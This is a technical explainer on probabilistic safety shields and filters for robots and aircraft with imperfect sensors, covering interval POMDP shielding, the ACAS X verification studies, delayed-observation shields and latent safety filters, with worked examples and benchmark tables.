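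**2. Compute intervals for the error rates.** Labelled images give a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each label in each state. For example, TaxiNet correctly labelled 101 of 398 images from the far left, which gives an interval of about 0.21 to 0.30 at 95% confidence. To have 95% confidence in all 256 entries of a table with 16 states and 16 labels, each interval can have at most a 0.05 / 256 ≈ 0.0002 probability of missing the true value. This widens the interval in the example to about 0.18 to 0.34. The confidence in the whole table is called λ.

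**3. Track the possible beliefs.** Each choice of error rates within the intervals leads to a different belief. The exact set of these beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute, so the shield stores only a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. After every action and label, it updates the bounds with linear programs, which find the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Bayes' rule multiplies unknown beliefs by unknown error rates. These products are not linear, so the shield replaces each one with linear constraints that every possible value satisfies. The bounds may be wider than necessary, but they never exclude a possible belief.

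**4. The shield tests each action in the worst case.** It allows an action only if, for every belief within the bounds, the base shield would allow that action with probability at least β.

The paper illustrates the last two steps with two states that never change. The belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network reports a label that has probability 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The new belief in state 1 is lowest if the old belief was 0.4, the label has probability 0.7 in state 1 and it has probability 0.4 in state 2:

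(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538

The opposite extremes give an upper bound of 0.871. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it with β = 0.5 and blocks it with β = 0.6. A shield that used the midpoint of each interval would compute a belief of 0.727 and allow the action for both values of β.

The bounds hold even if the error rates change from step to step within their intervals, so the shield is more cautious than necessary when the rates are fixed.

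### The double guarantee

The shield's guarantee contains one probability inside another:

Pr over the data [ Pr(the robot stays in C for H steps) ≥ (βγ)ᴴ ] ≥ λ

The outer probability concerns the labelled images, which produce intervals that contain the true error rates with probability at least λ. The inner probability concerns the robot's runs. At each step, there is a probability of at least β that the base shield allows the chosen action, and an allowed action keeps the robot in C with probability at least γ. The robot therefore stays in C for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ.

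The guarantee holds only if the robot is certain to start in C and takes only actions that the shield allows. The shield must therefore always allow at least one action while the robot is still in C.

The proof in the appendix also needs a condition that the theorem does not state. The proof multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if each action is safe with probability at least β given both the history and that the robot has stayed in C so far. The shield's test conditions only on the history. Suppose the belief assigns probability 0.95 to the robot having already left C, and the base shield allows every action outside C. An action could then pass the test with β = 0.95 even if it is certain to be unsafe for a robot still in C.

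The step is valid if leaving C is permanent and the base shield allows no action outside C. Only states in C then contribute to the probability that an action is safe, so learning that the robot is still in C can only raise that probability. TaxiNet meets these conditions because its model has a failure state from which no action can return the aircraft to safety.

With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, the guarantee for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰ = 0.358. For 100 steps it is 0.006, so the theorem is useful only for short missions or thresholds very close to 1.

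### Five shields on four benchmarks

The paper compares the interval shield with four others:

- A *single-belief* shield uses point estimates of the error rates and tracks one belief.
- A *sampled* shield tracks up to 500 beliefs drawn from the possible ones. It is faster than the interval shield but may miss the worst belief.
- A *current-label* shield ignores the history.
- The *support-based* shield of Carr and colleagues tracks which states are possible and ignores their probabilities.

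The four benchmarks are TaxiNet, a grid with obstacles, a cart that balances a pole, and a rover that must refuel. In each run, a trained controller proposes actions, and the shield replaces any action it blocks with a random allowed one. A run ends in failure, gets stuck or reaches the time limit safely. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed, then the percentage that got stuck, over 200 runs per condition.

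| Shield | TaxiNet (16 states, 16 labels) | Obstacles (50 states, 3 labels) | Cart and pole (82 states, 82 labels) | Refuelling (344 states, 29 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 25.5; 21.5 | 5.5; 80.5 | Too slow | Too slow |
| Sampled | 26.5; 26.5 | 8.5; 86 | 0.5; 0 | 0; 100 |
| Single-belief | 35.5; 15.5 | 16; 52.5 | 1.5; 0 | 0; 84 |
| Current-label | 8.5; 91.5 | 1; 99 | 1.5; 0 | 0; 97.5 |
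| Support-based | 9; 91 | 1; 99 | 1.5; 0 | Too large |

On TaxiNet, the support-based shield has no winning region, and no run finished safely. The network confuses so many states that every reachable support includes states that require conflicting actions. With the cart and pole, a single label almost identifies the state, and all the shields that could run did equally well. The interval shield is most useful between these extremes, where labels are ambiguous but the history and the probabilities still help.

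The interval shield's advantage on TaxiNet, a failure rate of 25.5% against 35.5% for the single-belief shield, is less certain than these figures suggest. With 200 runs each, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (20% to 32% and 29% to 43%). The table also shows each shield at its own best threshold out of nine, and picking the lowest of several noisy results tends to understate the failure rate. The interval shield did best at a threshold of 0.90, where the single-belief shield failed in 36% of runs. At 0.95, the difference almost disappeared, with the interval shield failing in 34% of runs and the single-belief shield in 35.5%.

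A separate TaxiNet experiment varied the width of the intervals and used unfavourable error rates. At a threshold of 0.90, the lowest failure rates were 27% for the interval shield and 29.5% for the single-belief shield. The interval shield got stuck in 19.5% of those runs, compared with 0.5% for the single-belief shield.

The ranking changes if the aim is to complete as many runs safely as possible. On TaxiNet, the single-belief shield completes 63% of runs safely and the interval shield 53%. On the refuelling problem, the current-label shield completes 97% safely and fails in the other 3%. Whether getting stuck is acceptable depends on the machine. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop and call for help, which may be much better than leaving the taxiway.

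The interval shield is also slower. On TaxiNet, it took 83 milliseconds per decision on average, compared with 21 for the sampled shield and 0.009 for the single-belief shield.

The paper also compared these shields with the conformal shield, using the images from the simulated wheeled robot. At its most cautious setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. The interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. At its most permissive setting, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. These results are less certain than those in the main comparison because the confidence intervals for the belief-based shields are wider. They are as wide as 100 runs would give, although the caption reports 200.

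### Certified and measured safety

Since γ = 1 in all four benchmarks, the certified probability of safety is βᴴ. The paper compares it with the share of runs that did not fail:

| Benchmark | β | Certified | Did not fail | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, 20 steps | 0.85 | 3.9% | 56.5% | 12% |
| TaxiNet, 20 steps | 0.90 | 12.2% | 74.5% | 21.5% |
| TaxiNet, 20 steps | 0.95 | 35.8% | 66% | 26.5% |
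| Obstacles, 25 steps | 0.85 | 1.7% | 88% | 65% |
| Obstacles, 25 steps | 0.90 | 7.2% | 88% | 71% |
| Obstacles, 25 steps | 0.95 | 27.7% | 94% | 81% |

The measured values are far above the certified ones, partly because the theorem assumes the worst allowed risk at every step. But the comparison favors the shield, because a stuck run counts as one that did not fail, although it might have failed if it had continued. On the obstacle grid, most of the runs that did not fail were stuck. The theorem also assumes that a robot inside C never gets stuck.

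These tests used no camera. The simulator drew each label from error rates inside the intervals, so the guarantee's assumption always held. In a harsher version, an optimiser searched the intervals for fixed error rates that made the interval shield fail most often. On TaxiNet, the shield's lowest failure rate rose only from 25.5% to 27%, but the share of stuck runs rose from 21.5% to 34.5%.

### When the world differs from the data

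A sensor model can become wrong in two ways. The robot may visit states in different proportions than in the data, or the sensor's error rates in a given state may change.

A new policy causes the first kind of change. In the TaxiNet data, 85% of the images that the network labelled "straight" showed an aircraft that was heading straight. If the aircraft spent equal time in all three headings, the figure would be 62%, but the network's error rates in each state, and so the rows of the table, would stay the same. The interval shield uses these rows and works out from the history how likely each state is, so a new policy does not invalidate its sensor model.

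A conformal shield is more vulnerable because its guarantee is an average over all images. Suppose the predicted sets contain the true state for 99% of images near the centre line and 59% of images near the edge. If 90% of the calibration images come from near the centre, the average is 95%. For an aircraft that spends half its time near the edge, the average falls to 79%.

Even the rows can change with the policy if the error rate varies within a state. In the braking example, a controller that brakes earlier may spend more time at the far end of a bin, where the network detects the obstacle less often. The widened intervals of Cleaveland and colleagues allow for this.

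Rain, a dirty lens or a different airport causes the second kind of change. Confidence intervals offer little protection against it, because their width depends on the number of images and not on the variety of conditions. With 7,035 images of an aircraft heading straight, the 95% interval for the probability of a correct label is only 0.66 to 0.69. If rain reduces the true probability to 0.60, the guarantee no longer applies. Collecting more images in dry weather would narrow the interval and make the guarantee even more sensitive to rain.

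Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a check for this problem. They first verify an interval model from the original data, which gives a double guarantee like the one above. Before using the system in a new environment, they collect labelled images there and do the following for each state:

1. Start with all possible error rates equally likely.
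2. Update this distribution with the new counts.
3. Draw many sets of error rates from the updated distribution, and compute the share that falls inside the original intervals.

This share is the probability, given the new data, that the state still fits the model. If every state fits, the original safety bound carries over to the new environment. Wider intervals make a fit more likely but weaken the safety bound. The check reliably distinguished the original environment from changed ones in tests that included a simulated car using a camera to find its position on a hill.

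Peper and colleagues summarize the whole system by the median value over all states, because states with few new images have very low values that would otherwise dominate. But their theorem requires the probability that all states fit at once. The median can be much higher than this probability, since up to half of the states may fit badly. Even the lowest value over all states can be too high. If each of 20 states independently fits with probability 0.95, they all fit with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

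## What does each method conclude about the same robot?

A robot comes to a junction with two lanes ahead. An obstacle is in one of them, with probability 1/2 for each lane. The robot can enter a lane, where it reaches its goal if the lane is clear and collides if it is not, or it can look first. Each look returns a reading of "left" or "right" for the obstacle's position. Looking is always safe and does not move the obstacle, and errors in different readings are independent. Kaelbling et al. study a similar classic problem, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and an agent can listen before opening one.

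### With a perfect sensor

If readings are never wrong and the robot reads "left", the belief support shrinks from {left, right} to {left}, and the belief in "left" rises from 1/2 to 1. In the safety game, the opponent who picks the obstacle's lane can now pick only the left one, so entering the right lane is safe. The support-based shield allows only actions that are safe in every state the history has not ruled out, so it allows this move too. Probabilistic verification gives a collision probability of 0, so it also permits the move.

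### When no reading rules out a lane

If each reading is instead right 90% of the time, both readings are possible wherever the obstacle is, so the support stays {left, right} however often the robot looks. Entering either lane could then cause a collision. For an avoid specification, the game and the support-based shield therefore allow the robot only to look, which means it surely never collides but also never arrives.

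No policy satisfies the reach-avoid specification almost surely. The robot must enter a lane to reach the goal, but any sequence of readings that leads it to enter a lane can also occur when the obstacle is in that lane, so entering risks a collision. The winning region therefore does not contain the starting support, and no action is safe under a shield built from that region.

The support also doesn't reflect how strong the evidence is. After four readings of "left" in a row, the probability that the obstacle is on the right is only 1/6,562, but the shield still blocks the right lane.

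A few infallible readings would change the result. Belly and colleagues modify the tiger problem so that listening occasionally produces a signal that can occur only when the tiger is on one particular side. If 1% of the robot's looks gave a similarly conclusive signal, a support-based shield could let the robot look until it got one and then enter the free lane. With probability 1, the robot would arrive without a collision, after 100 looks on average.

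### Accepting a small risk

With the original 90% sensor, a designer who accepts some risk can use this policy: look until one reading leads by two, then enter the other lane. The policy needs three memory nodes, for a tie and for a lead of one on either side. To verify it, let f₀ be the probability of an eventual collision from a tie. Let f₊ and f₋ be the probabilities when the correct reading or the wrong reading leads by one. Then:

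f₊ = 0.1 · f₀

f₋ = 0.1 + 0.9 · f₀

f₀ = 0.9 · f₊ + 0.1 · f₋ = 0.01 + 0.18 · f₀

The solution is f₀ = 0.01 / 0.82 = 1/82, or about 1.2%. We can find the number of looks by taking the readings in pairs. Two readings agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If they disagree, they cancel out and the robot starts again, so it needs 2 / 0.82 ≈ 2.4 looks on average.

Bayes' rule gives the same risk. Each reading of "left" multiplies the odds that the obstacle is on the left by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and each reading of "right" divides them by 9. When one side leads by k readings, the odds that the obstacle is on that side are 9ᵏ to 1, so the probability of a collision is 1 / (1 + 9ᵏ). With a lead of two, the probability of at least one collision over 50 independent junctions is 1 − (81/82)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.46.

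| Lead before entering | Collision at one junction | Average looks per junction | At least one collision in 50 junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 1.0 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 1/82 | 2.4 | 46% |
| 3 | 1/730 | 3.7 | 6.6% |
| 4 | 1/6,562 | 5.0 | 0.8% |

The risk approaches but never reaches zero as the lead grows, so the robot can meet the reach-avoid specification limit-surely but not almost surely. To keep the chance of collision over all 50 junctions to at most 1%, the robot needs a lead of four, which takes about 250 looks in total, compared with about 122 for a lead of two.

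A shield that tracks a single belief and requires each action to be safe with probability at least 0.95 would block entry at a lead of one, where the belief is 0.9, and allow it at a lead of two, where the belief is 0.988. The threshold alone guarantees only a 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% chance of passing 50 junctions safely. A robot that enters at a lead of two has a 54% chance, because its belief is above the threshold each time it enters.

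A planner that maximises reward has no explicit risk limit, so the lead it chooses depends on the penalty for a collision. If each look has a penalty of 1 and a collision has a penalty C greater than that of a safe passage, a policy with lead k has an average total penalty of C / (1 + 9ᵏ) plus the average number of looks. A lead of two minimises this total when C is between about 16 and 120. For a higher C, the robot should wait for a larger lead.

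In the tiger problem of Kaelbling et al., listening costs 1, the right door earns 10 and the tiger costs 100. With readings that are right 85% of the time, the best long-run policy opens a door at a lead of two. With 65% accuracy, it waits for a lead of five. The probability of meeting the tiger is still about 3% per door in the first case and 4% in the second:

1 / (1 + (0.85/0.15)²) ≈ 0.030

1 / (1 + (0.65/0.35)⁵) ≈ 0.043

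### When the error rates are uncertain

The figure of 1/82 requires the sensor to be right exactly 90% of the time. Suppose tests show only that the probability of reading "left" is between 0.80 and 0.95 if the obstacle is on the left, and between 0.05 and 0.20 if it is on the right. Call these two probabilities x and y. After the readings left, left, left, right, the belief in "left" is:

x³(1 − x) / [x³(1 − x) + y³(1 − y)]

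At the point estimates x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, this is 0.0729 / (0.0729 + 0.0009) = 0.988.

If the rates are unknown but fixed, the lowest possible belief comes from x = 0.95, which makes the contradictory fourth reading least likely with the obstacle on the left, and y = 0.20:

0.0429 / (0.0429 + 0.0064) = 0.870

If the rates can change between looks, the worst case is x = 0.80 and y = 0.20 for the three "left" readings, then x = 0.95 and y = 0.05 for the "right" reading:

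(0.80³ × 0.05) / (0.80³ × 0.05 + 0.20³ × 0.95) = 0.0256 / 0.0332 = 0.771

| Reading | Belief in "left" at the point estimate | Lowest belief, fixed rates | Lowest belief, changing rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Left | 0.988 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| Left | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Right | 0.988 | 0.870 | 0.771 |

The two lower bounds differ only after the contradictory reading. Until then, the same rates are the worst choice at every step.

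The interval shield tracks a set of beliefs and allows for changing rates. With a threshold of 0.95, it would let the robot enter the right lane after the third reading but not after the fourth. The robot would then need two more "left" readings, which raise the lower bound to 0.931 and then 0.982. One "right" reading can outweigh two "left" readings because, in the worst case, it divides the odds by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, while each "left" reading multiplies them by only 0.80 / 0.20 = 4.

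Verifying the whole policy gives a different kind of answer. For the policy that waits for a lead of two, the worst sensor is right 80% of the time, and the probability of a collision is:

0.20² / (0.20² + 0.80²) = 1/17 ≈ 0.059

The result is the same whether the rates are fixed or change, because lower accuracy makes a collision more likely at every step of this policy. Over 50 junctions, the worst-case risk is 95%. Keeping it below 1% now requires a lead of seven instead of four.

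The policy would also enter the right lane after the history left, right, left, left. The interval shield would block that move because the risk after this history can be as high as 1 − 0.771 = 0.229. The verification result and the shield's decision are both correct. Verification averages over all histories, and this one occurs in only 1.7% of runs with the rates that make its risk so high, while the shield evaluates the risk after the history that has actually occurred.

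*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* measures how conservative its bounds are on TaxiNet, the aircraft benchmark, by comparing the shield's lower bound on each action's probability of safety with the lowest value among sampled beliefs. The average gap was 0.063 when the sampled error rates stayed fixed during a run and 0.048 when they could change. Allowing for changing rates therefore seems to explain only about a quarter of the 0.063 gap on this benchmark. Most of the rest probably comes from bounds that are looser than necessary, although the samples may also have missed the worst beliefs.

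### An obstacle that moves after the last look

Suppose the obstacle may change lanes unseen between the robot's last look and its entry. If it does so by chance, with probability 0.05, verification can include the move. With a lead of two, the collision probability becomes:

(1/82) × 0.95 + (81/82) × 0.05 = 5/82 ≈ 0.061

More looks can bring the risk close to 0.05 but not below it.

An opponent that controls the obstacle is worse for the robot. If the robot's policy is deterministic, an opponent that knows the policy and the readings can predict which lane the robot will enter and block it every time. The readings no longer help the robot, but choosing a lane at random does. If the robot enters the left lane with probability r, the opponent hits it with probability r by blocking the left lane and 1 − r by blocking the right. The larger of these is smallest at r = 1/2, so a coin toss keeps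 the robot safe with probability 1/2.

This is the game of matching pennies, in which two players each secretly choose a side of a coin and one wins if the sides match. *Regular Games with Imperfect Information Are Not That Regular* (2024) notes that turn-based games with hidden state can represent such simultaneous choices. The robot and the obstacle can therefore move in turn, provided neither sees the other's choice. If the obstacle can wait until it sees which lane the robot enters, every entry ends in a collision, even if the robot picks its lane by coin toss. Even when neither sees the other's choice, the coin toss achieves less here than at the bolted doors, because a wrong guess now causes a collision instead of sending the robot back for another try.

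If their model includes the move, the safety game and the support-based shield still allow the robot only to look. This is now true even with a perfect sensor, because the support is {left, right} again by the time the robot would enter. If the model omits the move and the sensor is perfect, the shield allows an entry that the opponent can turn into a collision.

### A state the model leaves out

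At some junctions both lanes may be blocked. If the model has only the states "left" and "right", none of the guarantees covers this case. Suppose it occurs at 1% of junctions and the robot follows the policy with a lead of two. At those junctions the robot is certain to collide once it enters a lane, so the overall risk rises from 0.012 to:

0.01 + 0.99 × (1/82) ≈ 0.022

The error is larger when the designer believes the sensor is perfect. If this sensor reports only the nearer obstacle, the model gives a collision probability of 0, but the real risk over 50 junctions is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%. The interval shield does not help, because its intervals cover errors in the readings but not a state missing from the model. Against a moving opponent, the coin toss no longer gives a probability of 1/2 either. A robot that only looks does not collide, but its safety proof does not cover this junction.

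Adding the state to the model lets the robot detect the problem. Suppose that when both lanes are blocked, the original sensor gives either reading with probability 1/2. After five readings of each kind, the probability that both lanes are blocked is:

(0.01 × 0.5¹⁰) / (0.01 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.99 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵) ≈ 0.63

The robot could then turn back. In the model with two states, the same ten readings are a tie, and the robot keeps looking until it has two more of one reading than the other.

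The model's state must also include errors that persist. If a reflection causes the wrong reading and lasts as long as the robot stands at the junction, every look repeats the error. The risk is then 1/10, however large a lead the robot waits for. The support-based shield's avoid guarantee still holds when the model omits this persistence, because it does not assume that errors are independent.

### The methods side by side

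The timings in this table come from the TaxiNet tests in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. The worst-case complexity results are for models that list their states explicitly.

| Method | Assumption about the environment | What it tracks | Form of the guarantee | Computational cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety game | An opponent picks any outcome the model allows | Belief support | The robot surely avoids bad states | Exponential in the number of states in the worst case | The robot is safe but never arrives |
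| Support-based shield | The model includes every possible transition and reading; probabilities do not matter | Belief support | Every controller that obeys the shield avoids bad states; fair ones also reach the goal almost surely if the shield is built for reach-avoid | Exponential in advance in the worst case, then microseconds per decision | A very unlikely state blocks a useful action |
| Probabilistic verification | All probabilities are known | Belief, or the policy's memory | A probability such as 1/82, or bounds on it | Polynomial for a given finite-memory policy; no algorithm finds the best value for every POMDP | The error rates are wrong, or small risks add up over a long run |
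| Single-belief shield | All probabilities are known | One belief | Each allowed action is safe with at least a chosen probability | About 0.01 milliseconds per decision | The belief is too confident |
| Interval shield | Error rates lie within intervals and may change at every step | A set of beliefs | Each allowed action is safe with at least a chosen probability under every belief in the set | About 80 milliseconds per decision with 16 states; too slow for the larger benchmarks | A contradictory reading blocks a useful action |
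| Robust POMDP, solved as a game | An opponent picks probabilities or moves within set limits | A set of beliefs, one for each way the opponent may have chosen | A worst-case probability, such as 1/2 for the coin toss | Undecidable in general for a numerical limit without a time limit | The model is wrong about what the opponent sees or when it moves |

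## How far do the guarantees reach on real machines?

At the junction, every error rate was known or had known bounds. Engineers of real machines have to justify such figures, and they often leave things out of a model to keep it small enough to solve. ACAS X, which aviation authorities have accepted as a standard, shows how this affects a guarantee. It tells airline pilots to climb or descend when a collision is near, and it bases its advice on a belief.

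### ACAS X: computed as an MDP, flown as a POMDP

Large airliners must currently carry TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and applies hand-written rules. ACAS X instead looks up its advice in a table. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) explains how engineers compute this table from an MDP. For vertical advice, the state has five parts: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. In the model, the other aircraft (the "intruder") accelerates at random, and the pilot starts to follow an advisory after a random delay. A collision has a large cost, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a smaller one. A program works backwards from the moment horizontal separation is lost and stores a cost C(s,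 a) for every state s and advisory a, assuming the best choices afterwards.

In flight, the exact state is unknown. Altitude reports are rounded, and estimates of the intruder's bearing contain errors that persist from one reading to the next. The tracking software therefore outputs a belief, in the form of a set of weighted sample states. ACAS X picks the advisory a with the lowest average cost under this belief:

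Σₛ b(s) · C(s, a)

This method, known as QMDP, is optimistic because each C(s, a) assumes that the system will see the state from the next step on. In the look-alike aisles with pits on opposite sides, a robot that used QMDP might never move. If waiting carries almost no penalty, QMDP rates it as the best action, because it assumes the robot will see a moment later which aisle it is in. The calculation gives the same answer at every step. This probably matters less for ACAS X, whose sensors deliver new data every second whatever it advises.

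The table also makes ACAS X delay its advice when both aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude. ACAS X waits until the intruder drifts up or down, because an early choice might send the pilot the wrong way.

### What formal analysis found

von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, applied probabilistic model checking to an early version. They studied the last 40 seconds before two aircraft meet. In their model, a pilot who has not yet responded to a first climb or descend advisory starts to follow it with probability 1/6 each second. From the worst starting state, the probability of a near-collision was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴. When they considered only runs in which the pilot always reacts at once, it was 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times lower. In a typical remaining case, the intruder climbs faster and faster until ACAS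 X advises a descent, and from that moment its climb rate falls, so the two aircraft stay close.

The result also depended on the grid that replaced the continuous altitudes and speeds. The original grid spaced altitudes 100 feet apart, the same vertical distance that counts as a near-collision. Finer grids gave lower probabilities, which suggests, but does not prove, that the coarse grid overestimates the risk.

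*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) avoids the grid by describing the aircraft's motion with differential equations. For each advisory, it derives a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which the aircraft cannot come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other if the pilot complies.

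If an aircraft in level flight is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of g, the aircraft reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet. It needs another 2.4 seconds to be 100 feet above its old path. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, gaining those 100 feet takes about 10.6 seconds instead of 5.6. The version of the proof that includes delay is more conservative still, because it also covers a pilot who accelerates in the wrong direction during those five seconds.

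Jeannin and colleagues proved the safe regions correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. They then compared the regions with the advice stored in the ACAS X table, which combines two smaller tables of 698,819 and 38,053,125 points. Parts of the table were provably safe, and they sent the developers the counterexamples they found elsewhere. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* discusses similar conflicts between the theorem and the system's advice. A conflict is not always a fault, because advice that is unsafe by itself counts as a conflict even if ACAS X would strengthen or reverse it in time.

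The proof assumes that the pilot complies, that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that ACAS X knows the positions and speeds of both aircraft exactly. Later work relaxed the assumption about the intruder's motion. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game. *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, by Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, allows for accelerating aircraft, and its method served as an independent check of the final version of ACAS X.

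For hidden state, the important assumption is that the state is known exactly. The proof by Jeannin and colleagues covers the advice for a known state, whereas the system in flight averages over a belief and then adds further penalties, for example to prevent a descent near the ground. The evidence for the whole system comes from simulations and flights. Katz and colleagues report simulated encounters based on nine months of US radar data, 279 scripted test encounters in the air, and a nine-month trial in normal operations. The simulations also have gaps. Stroeve, Blom and colleagues write in *Modelling and Simulation of Intrinsic Uncertainties in Validation of Collision Avoidance Systems* that existing methods represent sensor noise and differences between pilots only to a limited extent.

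RTCA, a US organisation that develops aviation standards, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). By late 2025 the US aviation regulator had a technical standard for the airliner version, but the rules still required TCAS. Aircraft with either system will share airspace for years, so ACAS X uses the same messages as TCAS to stop two aircraft from choosing the same direction.

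### Acting on old data

A sensor can also report the state exactly but too late. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues built shields for this case in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023). The designer chooses a maximum delay of δ steps. At each step, the shield has the state s from δ steps ago and the actions a₁, …, a_δ the robot has taken since. These determine a belief support, the set of states the robot could be in now, so this is again a safety game with hidden state.

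The special structure of delay allows a simpler algorithm than listing all supports. It starts with the ordinary shield for no delay and adds one step of delay at a time. An action is allowed with delay δ if it passes this test:

it is in allowed_{δ−1}(s″; a₂, …, a_δ) for every state s″ that a₁ can lead to from s

After each round, the algorithm discards the states from which the robot can no longer guarantee safety, because a longer delay can never make them safe. In the worst case, the amount of computation still grows exponentially with the delay.

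Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with a deliberately reckless driving program. In one scenario, two cars approach a crossing without traffic lights. The model records each car's distance from the crossing in steps of 2 metres and its speed in steps of 1 metre per second, which gives about 1.1 million states. In the other scenario, pedestrians may move 1 metre in any direction every half second. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, a pedestrian could be 3 metres from the reported position, so the car has to brake earlier.

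The table shows how long each shield took to compute. Its last column comes from a separate grid world, where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. The no-delay figures for the car scenario come from *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends this work.

| Delay | Two cars | Car and pedestrian | Treasures collected in 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
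| None | 1.5 s | 0.8 s | 42.5 |
| 1 step | 13 s | 9 s | 34.3 |
| 2 steps | 48 s | 34 s | 31.5 |
| 3 steps | 167 s | 119 s | 26.8 |

The shielded cars had no collisions in any of the tests. A theorem rules out collisions in the game model, but the simulator results are only measurements, even though the researchers made the model cautious by overestimating acceleration and underestimating braking. In the pedestrian scenario, the shield occasionally got stuck, which cannot happen inside the winning region if the model is right. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to rounding errors. The car stayed safe on those occasions, but the theorem no longer guaranteed it.

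The thesis also describes a probabilistic shield for a simulated car park. Like the shield by Jansen and colleagues, it compares each action with the safest one available and does not limit the risk of the whole drive. Over 20 arrangements of pedestrians, an emergency brake was active 19% of the time on its own and 8% of the time alongside the shield. The shield alone kept about the same distance from pedestrians as the brake alone and gave a smoother ride on average, though the results varied widely.

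This model gives each pedestrian a new random velocity at every step. Real people who are halfway across a road usually keep walking, which the model does not capture because it does not track their previous velocity. Cano Córdoba acknowledges the simplification and argues that low walking speeds limit the error.

### Filters for continuous robots

Engineers who work with continuous motion usually call a shield a safety filter. One common type uses a control barrier function, a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter changes the command as little as possible while ensuring that h does not fall too fast:

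dh/dt ≥ −α · h

If h is the distance to a wall and α is 0.5 per second, a robot 4 metres away may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and at 1 metre it has to slow to 0.5 metres per second. In the model, the distance then never reaches zero.

When the robot does not know its exact position, the filter can use the robot's belief about it. Suppose the estimated distance is 4 metres, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. A cautious filter might subtract three standard deviations and treat the distance as 3.1 metres, which lowers the permitted speed to 1.55 metres per second. The probability that the true distance is below 3.1 metres is about 0.00135. A proof for such a filter must account for how the error changes as the robot moves and how small risks add up over time. It also needs a correct noise model, since some errors, such as those caused by reflections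 from a glass door, are not normally distributed.

For some hazards, nobody can write down a useful state. An engineer would struggle to list the variables that determine whether a bag of sweets will spill. A *latent safety filter* learns a substitute from recorded images and actions. A neural network compresses each observation into a list of numbers z, called the latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state z′ after an action, and a classifier ℓ(z) gives a negative value if z looks like a failure. The filter then learns a safety value for each action:

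Q(z, a) = min { ℓ(z), maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′) }

Q is the lowest safety margin that the robot will meet if it takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The formula resembles the backward calculation in a safety game, but here a learning program approximates the answer inside a learned model, so a high value of Q does not prove safety.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested such a filter on a robot arm that held an open bag of sweets. The robot could not directly determine where the sweets were in the bag. When a remote operator lifted the closed end too quickly, the filter took over and prevented the sharp pull. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) found that filters trained only with "safe" and "unsafe" labels get little warning before the last moment. With a smoother safety value, a real arm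 did its job safely in 80% of runs, up from 38%. Both results are measurements of particular robots and tasks.

### When the camera cannot see the hazard

A belief can represent uncertainty only about variables that the model contains. A learned model may lack a variable if its training data never revealed it. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this on a real robot arm with two kitchen-like tasks.

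In the first, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. A filter trained with a colour camera and an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A filter trained with only the colour camera failed in 17 of 20. This second filter often intervened well before the limit, but its replacement action usually left the pan on the hotplate because the learned model did not connect lifting the pan with cooling the wax. Late detection was therefore not the main cause of the failures.

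Kim and colleagues then trained a third filter that received only colour images but had to predict the infrared images as well. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it intervened earlier than the filter with the infrared camera and at more variable temperatures. Training with infrared images had helped it learn a useful response, but it still could not observe the temperature. Even with no failures in 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 80%.

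The second task used an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Camera images show a spill once it happens, but not whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model trained on camera images gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once.

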